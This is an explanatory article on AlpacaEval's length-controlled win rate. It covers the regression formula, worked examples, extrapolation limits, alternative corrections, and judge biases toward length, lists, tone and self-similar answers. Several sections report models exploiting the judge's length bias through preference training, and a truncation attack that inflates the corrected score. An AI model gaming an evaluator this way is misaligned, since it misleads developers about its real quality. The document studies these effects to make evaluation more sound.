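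The name of the score can also be ambiguous. *RainbowPO* uses "AlpacaEval2" for the length-controlled win rate, whereas EvalScope's AlpacaEval 2.0 reports only the raw win rate. He et al. avoid this problem by giving both figures for every model, but they describe the judge only as the official default, so readers have to work out which judge that was.

Because so many settings matter, a score from the public leaderboard is a poor baseline for measuring improvement. Most entries come from outside contributors, who generated the answers with their own settings, and AlpacaEval's maintainers offer to rerun a model only if it reaches the top five. Klu dates the official leaderboard's last update to 27 December 2024. To measure the effect of a training step, a developer should generate and judge new answers from the model before and after that step, changing nothing else. The developer should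 also keep both sets of answers so that another judge can compare them later.

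## Controlling for answer length

AlpacaEval's raw win rate depends heavily on how long a model's answers are. Dubois and colleagues showed this with GPT-4 Turbo, the version 2.0 baseline, which scores 50% against itself. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. The model and the judge were the same in all three runs, so a 14-point gain after fine-tuning could come from longer answers that one extra sentence in the prompt would also produce.

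The developers had known since version 1.0 that the judge favoured long answers. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, GPT-4 picked the longer answer 68% of the time when the two differed by more than 30 characters, and crowdworkers did so 64% of the time. Because people seemed to have a similar bias, the developers did not correct for it until leaderboard entries showed how easily models could exploit it.

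### How much preference training gains from length

Preference training can unintentionally exploit this bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains automatically generated replies to prompts from the HH dataset.

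The researchers grouped replies from before and after training by length, in bands of 20 tokens, and compared the average preference-model scores within each band. If training improved replies in ways unrelated to length, scores should rise within the bands. The researchers also ran PPO with the preference model replaced by a formula that rewarded a reply only for being close to a target length.

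| Data | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary PPO | Win rate, length as the only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators judged the win rates, which are against the supervised fine-tuned model. Training on length alone did about as well as training on a model of human preferences. The Stack replies were already near the length limit before training, which may be why length explains less of the gain on Stack.

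The judges' length bias can't explain all of this. Taking the longest of eight replies from the fine-tuned model gave a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those replies were longer than the length-trained model's. Training on length must have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

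### The regression

A model can influence the judge directly, through the content of its answers, or indirectly, through their length. In causal inference, a variable like length is called a mediator. To measure the direct effect, the length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model's answers if they had been as long as the baseline's.

To answer this, the package fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

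P(m beats b on x) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh((len_m − len_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

Here logistic(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m, b, x | The evaluated model, the baseline and the prompt |
| θ_m − θ_b | The model term: how strong the model is compared with the baseline when the other two terms are zero |
| len_m − len_b | The difference in length between the two answers to this prompt |
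| s | The standard deviation of that difference across prompts |
| φ | The length coefficient: how strongly the verdicts depend on length |
| γ_x | The difficulty of the prompt for the baseline; on prompts with a high value, other models tend to win |
| ψ_m − ψ_b | How strongly this model's results depend on that difficulty |

Dividing the length difference by s puts it on a common scale, and zero still means the answers are equally long. The tanh function is nearly linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Going from equal length to one standard deviation longer raises tanh by 0.76, but going from two to three standard deviations raises it by only 0.03. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh because they expected extra length to have less and less effect.

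The instruction term accounts for some prompts being easier to win than others. If the baseline is good at code, for instance, most models will lose on coding prompts regardless of answer length. Including this term makes the estimates of the other terms more precise.

One model's verdicts aren't enough to estimate how hard each of the 805 prompts is, so the developers estimated the difficulties from all the leaderboard's models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at one. They then held those difficulties fixed and fitted the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore requires estimating only three coefficients from its own 805 verdicts, and doesn't change other models' scores. The developers also penalised large coefficients, including φ, to avoid overfitting and a form of cheating described below.

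To get the LC win rate, the package removes the length term and averages the remaining predictions over all prompts:

LC win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

The length-controlled (LC) win rate keeps the symmetry of an ordinary win rate. Swapping the model and the baseline reverses the sign of every term, and logistic(−u) = 1 − logistic(u), so the two win rates add up to 100%. If one model has an LC win rate of 35% against another, the second has 65% against the first, and any model has exactly 50% against itself. The fitted coefficients can also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, even though the judge has never compared their answers.

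The correction applies only to the average. Ayyagari (2026) points out in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that it changes no individual verdict, so a developer who reads the saved comparisons will still find the judge's original length bias in them. The package's `is_recompute_metrics_only` option can calculate LC win rates from old verdicts without calling the judge again.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.6 and a length coefficient of 0.9. On one prompt, the instruction term is zero and the model's answer is 1.2 standard deviations longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1.2) is 0.83, the length term is 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.75. The total is −0.6 + 0.75 = 0.15, so the model's predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.15), or about 54%.

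Removing the length term leaves −0.6, and logistic(−0.6) is about 35%. The model's apparent lead came entirely from writing longer answers. The table gives the predictions for other lengths.

| Length of the model's answer | Length term | Total | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations shorter | −0.75 | −1.35 | 21% |
| Equal to the baseline's | 0 | −0.60 | 35% |
| 1.2 standard deviations longer | 0.75 | 0.15 | 54% |
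| 2.4 standard deviations longer | 0.89 | 0.29 | 57% |

Doubling the extra length from 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations adds only three points, because tanh has almost levelled off.

The length coefficient depends on the judge as well as the model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer had been lengthened. Three preferred the longer answer, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero is neutral. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. A developer who changes the judge therefore has to refit the regression, and a correction that lowers a verbose model's score with one judge could raise it with another.

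### When the estimate is an extrapolation

The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts on which the model wrote relatively long answers with prompts on which it wrote relatively short ones. If nearly all the model's answers are longer than the baseline's, the data contain hardly any evidence about what would happen at equal length, and the estimate comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve.

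Suppose a model's answers are on average 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 300. For an answer 700 characters longer, tanh is 0.98, and for one 1,300 characters longer it is 1.00. The length term is then almost the same on every prompt, and the regression can estimate the sum of the model term and φ but has trouble dividing it between them. If the sum is 0.3, all of these divisions fit the verdicts about equally well:

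| Model term | Length coefficient φ | Predicted win rate at actual lengths | Predicted win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.9 | 57% | 35% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 57% | 57% |

The penalties on the coefficients then largely determine the result. A penalty on φ shrinks the estimated effect of length, so it would tend to leave a verbose model's score too high.

Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which here means that the model gives both relatively long and relatively short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check for it and describes a result that looks suspicious. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a stronger model's answers made its own answers 1,883 characters longer on average and raised its LC win rate by 7.0 points, but its best gains on two versions of MixEval-Hard,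 a test with known correct answers, were only 2.5 and 5.1 points. Another training run gained 7.7 and 6.0 points on those two versions, but only 5.1 on the LC win rate.

The two tests measure different abilities, so this does not prove that the correction failed. In a more extreme case from the same experiments, the model's answers grew by about 10,000 characters and its LC win rate still rose by 1.9 points. The baseline's answers average about 2,000 characters, so almost none of the evidence for that score can have come from comparing answers of similar length.

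Developers can check for this problem by counting the prompts on which the model's answer is shorter than the baseline's. If there are only a few, they can prompt the model for shorter answers, as the paper suggests, so that the judge compares answers of similar length. The number of prompts also matters. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), which uses AlpacaEval's regression to compare translations, puts the minimum at about 400 prompts per comparison and reports only raw win rates for smaller sets.

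### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues gave several models the instructions to be concise or detailed and calculated both win rates.

| Model | No extra instruction: raw, LC | Raw, concise to detailed | LC, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 50.0%, 50.0% | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 15.8%, 30.2% | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
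| Claude 2.1 | 15.7%, 25.3% | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3%, 23.7% | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2%, 19.3% | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

For the baseline, the range from concise to detailed shrinks from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappears. Their measure of length gameability is the standard deviation across the three instructions, relative to the size of the score. It falls from about 25% to 10%. (The documentation gives roughly 21% and 6%.)

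The relative measure makes the improvement look more uniform than it is. For GPT-4 the range shrinks only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grows from 5.4 to 6.2. These models' LC win rates are much higher than their raw ones, so a similar range in points is a smaller proportion of the score. The range in points matters when comparing models with similar scores. Claude 2.1 is five points behind GPT-4 when neither has an extra instruction, but matches it when only Claude 2.1 has the detailed instruction. Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, since an instruction to be brief can make a model leave out something useful.

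*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that developers could still influence the corrected score. For a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey word limits, changing only the limit in the prompt moved the LC win rate between 23% and 29%. That range is larger than many reported gains from new training methods.

The correction also rearranged the public leaderboard. These figures are from March 2024, with lengths in characters:

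| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | None |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6% | 38.1% | Up 8 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | Down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | Down 8 |
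| Guanaco-7B | 1,364 | 2.9% | 2.9% | Down 7 |

Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, mostly rose when length was controlled for. The largest falls were among open models that had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's length bias. The falls don't show that developers exploited the bias deliberately, since ordinary preference training can lengthen answers by itself.

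The correction can differ between models whose answers are similar in length. GPT-4 and Guanaco-7B wrote answers of almost identical average length, yet GPT-4 gained more than 14 points and Guanaco-7B gained nothing. This is partly because scores near zero have less room to move. But Guanaco-7B would still have reached about 5.6% if its log odds had risen by as much as GPT-4's, so the verdicts on its answers evidently depended less on length.

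A score that is hard to manipulate could still be a poor guide to what people prefer, so Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's rankings with those of Chatbot Arena. With length control, the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test of the difference gave p = 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that length control makes the score harder to manipulate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves agreement with people. The uncorrected ranking already agreed closely with the Arena's, so there was little room for improvement.

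### The truncation attack

Anyone who knows the formula can try to exploit it. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack that cuts most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaves intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the short answers lose and the full-length ones win, a simple regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would usually win if all its answers were as long as the baseline's.

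The developers truncated answers from GPT-4. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but their length-controlled (LC) win rate was 25.9% without a penalty on the length coefficient φ. The penalty keeps φ smaller, so the regression attributes more of the losses to the model itself. This reduced the LC win rate to 12.2%, and the developers found that the penalty had almost no effect on ordinary models.

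The truncated answers still have an LC win rate more than three times their raw win rate. But GPT-4's untouched answers have an LC win rate of 30% to 38%, depending on the version, so this particular attack lowers the score. It is also easy to detect by looking at a few answers.

### Other ways to correct for length

Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with two simpler methods that AlpacaEval users had proposed.

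| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Length gameability | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The **length-balanced** win rate is the average of two win rates, one for the prompts on which the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those on which it is shorter. It is easy to understand, but unstable when one group is small. If a model's answers are longer on 780 prompts and shorter on 25, each verdict in the small group moves the final score by up to two percentage points, compared with about 0.1 for a verdict in the raw win rate. Truncation probably works so well against this method because half the score comes from the few intact answers that are longer than the baseline's.

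**Length normalisation** divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. It resists truncation better than the regression does and comes fairly close to it on the other two measures. But the result is no longer a win rate, so two models' scores against each other needn't add up to 100%. It also adjusts every model with the same average length difference by the same factor, whether or not the judge rewarded that model for length.

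LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a separate length correction for Chatbot Arena's human votes. It adds length to the regression that produces the Arena's scores, measured as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520, whereas it counts the same in AlpacaEval's formula. Correcting for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, so human voters reward length too.

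The Arena estimates a single length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each model. A shared effect is safer for a model whose answers are always long, because comparisons between other models help to estimate the effect. But the result will be wrong for a model whose extra text is unusually useful or unusually empty.

Both corrections rely on observational data. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through its reasoning, which makes it longer and better. A regression may attribute some of that improvement to length. Randomly assigning models to write long or short answers would give better evidence, and LMSYS hoped to run such trials.

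*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes changing the prompts instead. Its version of AlpacaEval adds a word limit to 802 of the 805 prompts. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer is also the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically, so padding brings no benefit, but the score now also depends on how well a model follows length limits. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version exceeded the limit on 49% of prompts and so lost on those prompts however good its answers were.

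### Reading the raw and LC win rates together

The two win rates are most informative alongside the average answer length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports all three for models before and after preference training:

| Model | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.6% | 22.9% | 303 |
| The same model after DPO | 25.8% | 26.3% | 308 |
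| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 14.7% | 13.9% | 296 |
| The same model after DPO | 12.6% | 23.3% | 218 |

For the Llama 3 model, both win rates rose by a little over three points, while answer length barely changed. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, and the result hardly depends on the regression used to control for it.

The Llama 2 model's results are harder to interpret. Its answers became 26% shorter, its raw win rate fell by about two points, and its LC win rate rose by more than nine. By the raw win rate alone, training made the model slightly worse. The LC win rate suggests a large improvement that the shorter answers hid, which is plausible, but almost all of that improvement comes from the length correction. Comparing the old and new models directly, with both prompted to write answers of similar length, would be a good way to check.

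The opposite pattern, a higher raw win rate and a lower LC win rate, is common after preference training. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with eight methods. Before this training, the model had a raw win rate of 32.9% and an LC win rate of 16.4%. The table shows how much each method changed these rates, in percentage points.

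| Method | Change in raw win rate | Change in LC win rate |
|---|---|---|
| APO-hinge-zero | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| AOT | +3.0 | −1.4 |
| DPO-hinge | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| DPO | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| APO-hinge-Softplus | +1.2 | −3.7 |
| APO | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| EXO | −1.7 | −3.2 |
| Margin-sigmoid | −1.8 | −2.5 |

Six methods raised the raw win rate, but only APO-hinge-zero also raised the LC win rate. DPO-hinge lowered the LC win rate by only 0.02 points. Yao and colleagues see this as a sign that the judge's preference for long answers inflated the raw gains. That is a reasonable reading of the overall pattern, but the individual results are weak evidence. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so APO-hinge-zero's gain of 0.7 points doesn't establish that it improved the model at equal length.

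Their set-up also makes the LC figures less certain. They used the version 1.0 baseline, text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The correction halves even the untrained model's score, which suggests that its answers were mostly much longer than the baseline's. If so, all nine LC win rates are partly extrapolations. The results table doesn't include answer lengths, which would have helped readers judge how serious this is.

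AlpacaEval's length correction is meant to remove only the advantage that longer answers have with the judge. If two models differ only in length and the regression is right, their LC win rates should be the same. A lower LC win rate therefore means either that the model's answers would be worse at equal length or that the regression has overcorrected. A lower rate is easy to misread as a penalty for writing more, which is how *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes it. The paper discusses a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences, whose answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained with a simple rule based on model size. The model scored poorly on AlpacaEval 2, and the paper suggests that the length correction was the likely cause.

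The choice between raw and LC win rates matters much less when answers are similar in length. In the Thai-English translation study, the two were within one or two points of each other, probably because the source text largely determines how long a translation should be. As a similar check on open-ended prompts, developers can use the saved verdicts to calculate a raw win rate on only the prompts where the two answers have nearly the same length. This leaves fewer prompts, and they may be easier or harder than the rest, but the result doesn't depend on the regression. Ayyagari used two length adjustments to recheck 15 expected orderings between pairs of models. He flagged one ordering as confounded by length, and in another case one of the adjustments removed a disagreement between judges.

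## What length control does not correct

The length-controlled (LC) win rate adjusts for the length of an answer. Lists, a polite tone or a resemblance to GPT-4's own writing can also sway the judge, and the regression has no term for any of them. The correction may also take away credit that a model deserves, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

### When a longer answer is better

One AlpacaEval prompt asks "what language does argentina people speak". Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), who proposed SimPO as an alternative to DPO, show how two of their fine-tuned models answered. One replied in a sentence that the language is Spanish, similar to that of neighbouring countries. The other named the dialect and listed three of its features. Meng and colleagues consider the second answer better because it is detailed and easy to read. It does contain more information, but it wrongly states that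 Argentines may pronounce "c" and "z" as "sh", which is how many of them pronounce "ll" and "y".

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate what the extra text contributes from everything else. They split an answer's quality, as a judge perceives it, into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much content the answer has beyond what the prompt determines. On this account, length affects the win rate because longer answers usually contain more information.

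To test this, they told GPT-4 Turbo to change its answers in various ways and had AlpacaEval's usual judge compare the results with its ordinary answers. The figures are from an earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024).

| Change to the answers | Entropy | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 50.0% |
| More detailed | 0.59 | 65.8% |
| More concise | 0.48 | 16.0% |
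| More logical | 0.57 | 53.9% |
| Same answer repeated three times | 0.57 | 12.7% |
| Padded with broad, unrelated details | 0.58 | 11.9% |
| Self-contradictory | 0.56 | 9.9% |
| Toxic | 0.59 | 4.6% |

An answer repeated three times is three times as long but loses most comparisons, so the judge evidently does not reward length for its own sake. The gain from asking for more detail therefore probably comes partly from the content of the extra text.

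The experiment is weaker evidence for the formula because its results show only that desirability and information mass both matter. They also fit the formula in the earlier version of the paper, which multiplied the two instead of adding them. Entropy is also a crude measure of useful information. It is the same for the detailed answers as for the toxic ones, and a false statement can add as much to it as a true one.

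Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the LC win rate rests on a "simplifying assumption" that developers want to compare two models as if their answers were equally long. The assumption is reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning did more than lengthen the answers, but it is less suitable for predicting which model people will prefer, because they will read the answers at their actual length.

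Corrections for preference models rely on a similar assumption. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average score a preference model gives to replies of each length and subtracts it. This assumes that the true difference in quality between two replies does not, on average, depend on their lengths. The method raised the accuracy of 33 preference models by an average of 3.1 points on RewardBench, a test in which the better reply is known. The effect on individual models ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 9.2. The assumption therefore seems useful on average, though it is surely false for some prompts.

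### Comparing answers of matched length

Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca as an alternative to the regression. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five new baseline answers to each of the 805 prompts: one of up to 200 words, one of 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares each of the evaluated model's answers with the baseline answer in the same length band.

The regression uses comparisons between answers of different lengths to estimate what the verdict would be at equal length. AdapAlpaca compares answers of similar length directly, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the length effect. The two methods also measure slightly different things, because the regression estimates how the model would do if it wrote as much as the baseline, whereas AdapAlpaca makes the baseline write about as much as the model.

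To check the results, 25 researchers and professionals with expertise in language models compared the answers. Five people judged each part of the data. All figures in the table are win rates, and "enhanced" answers come from a prompt that asks for detailed, relevant and logical replies.

| Model and answers | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, LC | People, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
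|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 11.1% | 25.7% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5% | 56.5% | 42.6% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 13.2% | 31.0% | 8.6% | 7.4% |
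| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.6% | 48.9% | 40.6% | 43.2% | 44.0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, because the LC win rate differs from people's choices by as much as 24 points, while AdapAlpaca's differs by only about one. But this comparison is unfair to the LC win rate. With the usual baseline, people saw answers of different lengths, and their choices include any preference for longer ones. The LC win rate is meant to remove that preference, so it should differ from their choices.

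It is fairer to compare the LC win rate with people's choices at matched length. By this standard, it is only about two points too low for GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers, but more than nine points too low for the enhanced answers of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama, and 18 to 22 points too high for the concise answers of Llama and Qwen. The correction seems to overrate those concise answers. This may be another case of extrapolation, since nearly all such answers are probably shorter than the baseline's.

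The matched comparisons are also imperfect. The shortest band can pair a 40-word answer with a 190-word baseline, so length may still count against very concise answers. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that making a model write to a fixed length can change the quality of its answers.

Their new baseline answers also test length control, because the same model wrote them in five length bands. Against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, the LC win rate rises from 43.8% for the shortest band to 54.3% for answers of 600 to 800 words. It then falls to 36.2% for the longest band, although those answers won 67.0% of the actual comparisons. The LC win rate is therefore unreliable for a model that always writes very long answers.

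With the usual baseline, the raw win rate in every row is within about six points of people's choices, so these people liked longer answers almost as much as the judge did. The group was small and unrepresentative, and the LC win rate agrees slightly better with Chatbot Arena's ranking than the raw one does. Still, a developer whose users resemble this group would predict those users' choices better from the raw win rate.

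AdapAlpaca can also measure how much of a gain from fine-tuning remains when the compared answers are matched in length. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of Tülu 2, an open chat model, before and after DPO.

| Model | Average words, before and after DPO | Gain in raw win rate | Gain at matched length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 204, 283 | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Tülu 2 13B | 193, 277 | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
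| Tülu 2 70B | 184, 267 | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain remains. This probably overstates the share, because all three models start from higher win rates against the matched baselines, where the same improvement adds more points. Measured in log odds, 53% to 67% remains. By either measure, length accounts for a considerable part of DPO's apparent benefit, but not all of it.

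Matching lengths, however, does not penalise a model for writing too much. In one example from Hu and colleagues' paper, a model wrote more than 500 words when asked whether a tweet was offensive. The judge preferred this answer to the much shorter usual baseline, while people preferred the baseline. With a baseline of similar length, the judge and people agreed. That agreement came from replacing a suitably short answer with another long one, though Hu and colleagues present it as a success for AdapAlpaca. A developer who uses matched baselines should therefore check separately whether the model's answers are a sensible length.

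### Lists, formatting and tone

The *AlpacaEval* documentation reports that judges also favor answers with lists. When only one of two answers contained a list, the version 1.0 judge chose it 69% of the time, crowdworkers 61%, and Claude, as a judge, 58%. The documentation also concludes, from a reading of some of the verdicts, that judges give more weight to style than to content such as factual accuracy.

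In one example from the documentation, a judge that explains its choices compared two answers to a prompt from the HH dataset asking how the US states got their names. It preferred the baseline's answer and mentioned its bold headings, wider range of examples and clear structure. The two answers translate "Alabama" differently, as "thicket clearers" and "plant gatherers", but the explanation does not cover which is right.

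Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured the effect of style on another test, Arena-Hard-Auto. It has 500 prompts, and its standard judge is the same GPT-4 Turbo model that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses. The researchers asked judges for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria, then calculated how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores. The averages over four judges were:

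| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

These correlations don't establish that style determines the verdict. A judge that likes an answer may give it good marks for everything, and correctness also has a high correlation. A second experiment is more informative because the researchers altered all of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model's answers in one respect and measured how much the model's score fell.

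| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The model's score fell far more when its tone was irritating than when every answer contained a serious error. Part of this difference may be due to the size of the changes, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and the error affects only one statement. The judge in this experiment was GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model that may be worse at noticing errors. Some of the loss from compression is ordinary length bias, which AlpacaEval would partly correct. Feuer and colleagues caution against assuming that every test with a language-model judge has the same biases. But the experiment shows that a judge can overlook an error in an answer that is otherwise well written.

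The same bias can affect a fine-tuning run. Feuer and colleagues compared three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, each with and without additional DPO training, on Arena-Hard-Auto and on 19 tests with known answers.

| Supervised fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard-Auto, before and after DPO | Change in world knowledge | Change in instruction following | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3, 12.4 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
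| Magpie | 18.0, 40.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2, 13.8 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

DPO more than doubled the judged score in two of the three cases, while world knowledge fell slightly in all three. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. Outside the judged test, only the Magpie model's gain in safety is large enough to suggest a substantial improvement. A developer who looked only at the judged score would have greatly overestimated how much DPO improved the models.

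Dubois and colleagues suggest extending their regression to other biases. For lists, a developer could add a term such as

φ_list × tanh((lists_m − lists_b) / s_list)

where lists_m and lists_b are the numbers of lists in the model's and the baseline's answers, and s_list is the standard deviation of the difference. Setting this term to zero along with the length term estimates the win rate at equal length and with equally many lists. Huang and colleagues report that their method also works for formatting features and for GPT-4's verdicts.

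These corrections have the same limitation as length control, because a list is sometimes the best way to answer. They also apply only to features that software can measure, so they can adjust for lists and headings but not for false statements. A developer who sees a higher LC win rate after training should count the lists, headings and bold phrases in the old and new answers. If formatting has increased a lot and scores on tests with known answers have not improved, much of the gain may come from presentation.

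### Answers that resemble the judge's own

AlpacaEval's leaderboard carries a warning that judges may favour models fine-tuned on the judge's own outputs. This matters to many developers because GPT-4 generated a lot of training data, including the replies in HH-Golden. A model trained to imitate those replies may gain an advantage with a GPT-4 judge just by sounding like GPT-4.

Dubois and colleagues looked for self-preference by having three models judge the same five models against a GPT-4 Turbo baseline. Each row gives one judge's win rates.

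| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0% | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, and Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large even rate GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own. The maintainers conclude that self-preference is a smaller problem than length bias. They add, without giving figures, that fine-tuning on the judge's outputs does not seem to affect the win rate as much.

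The order is stable partly because these models are far apart in quality, but the gaps between them vary widely with the judge. Claude 3 Opus leads Mistral Large by 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 15.1 with Claude, and 2.0 with Mistral. The choice of judge therefore changes the gap by up to 13 points, which is much larger than many reported gains from fine-tuning, and the change is in the direction that self-preference would predict.

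The table also can't answer the question for fine-tuned models, because it includes none trained on another model's answers. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on GPT-4's replies and another on replies of similar quality from a different company's model, then have judges from both companies compare the two copies' answers. In an ordinary fine-tuning run, a developer can at least have the old and new answers compared by a judge unrelated to the source of the training data. If the gain appears only with the related judge, the model has probably become more like the source of its training data rather than better.

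### Training towards the judge

Fine-tuning can also produce answers that suit the judge better than they suit people, even if the judge supplied none of the training data. SimPO's best-known model may be an example. The method scores a reply by its average log probability per token,

(β / number of tokens) × log π(y|x)

and trains the chosen reply to beat the rejected one by a set margin. It needs no reference model. Meng and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-9B-it, a small chat model from Google. For each training prompt, Gemma wrote up to five replies, and a preference model ranked them to create the preference pairs. The researchers later submitted the result to Chatbot Arena.

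| Model | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Average characters | Chatbot Arena rank, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 38.1% | 51.1% | 1,571 | 36th |
| The same model after SimPO | 65.9% | 72.4% | 1,833 | 25th |

The 9-billion-parameter SimPO model's LC win rate of 72.4% implies that it would beat the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, in almost three quarters of comparisons at equal length. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored only 55.0%. Yet human voters ranked 24 models above the SimPO model. Length can't explain its high score, because its answers are shorter on average than the baseline's.

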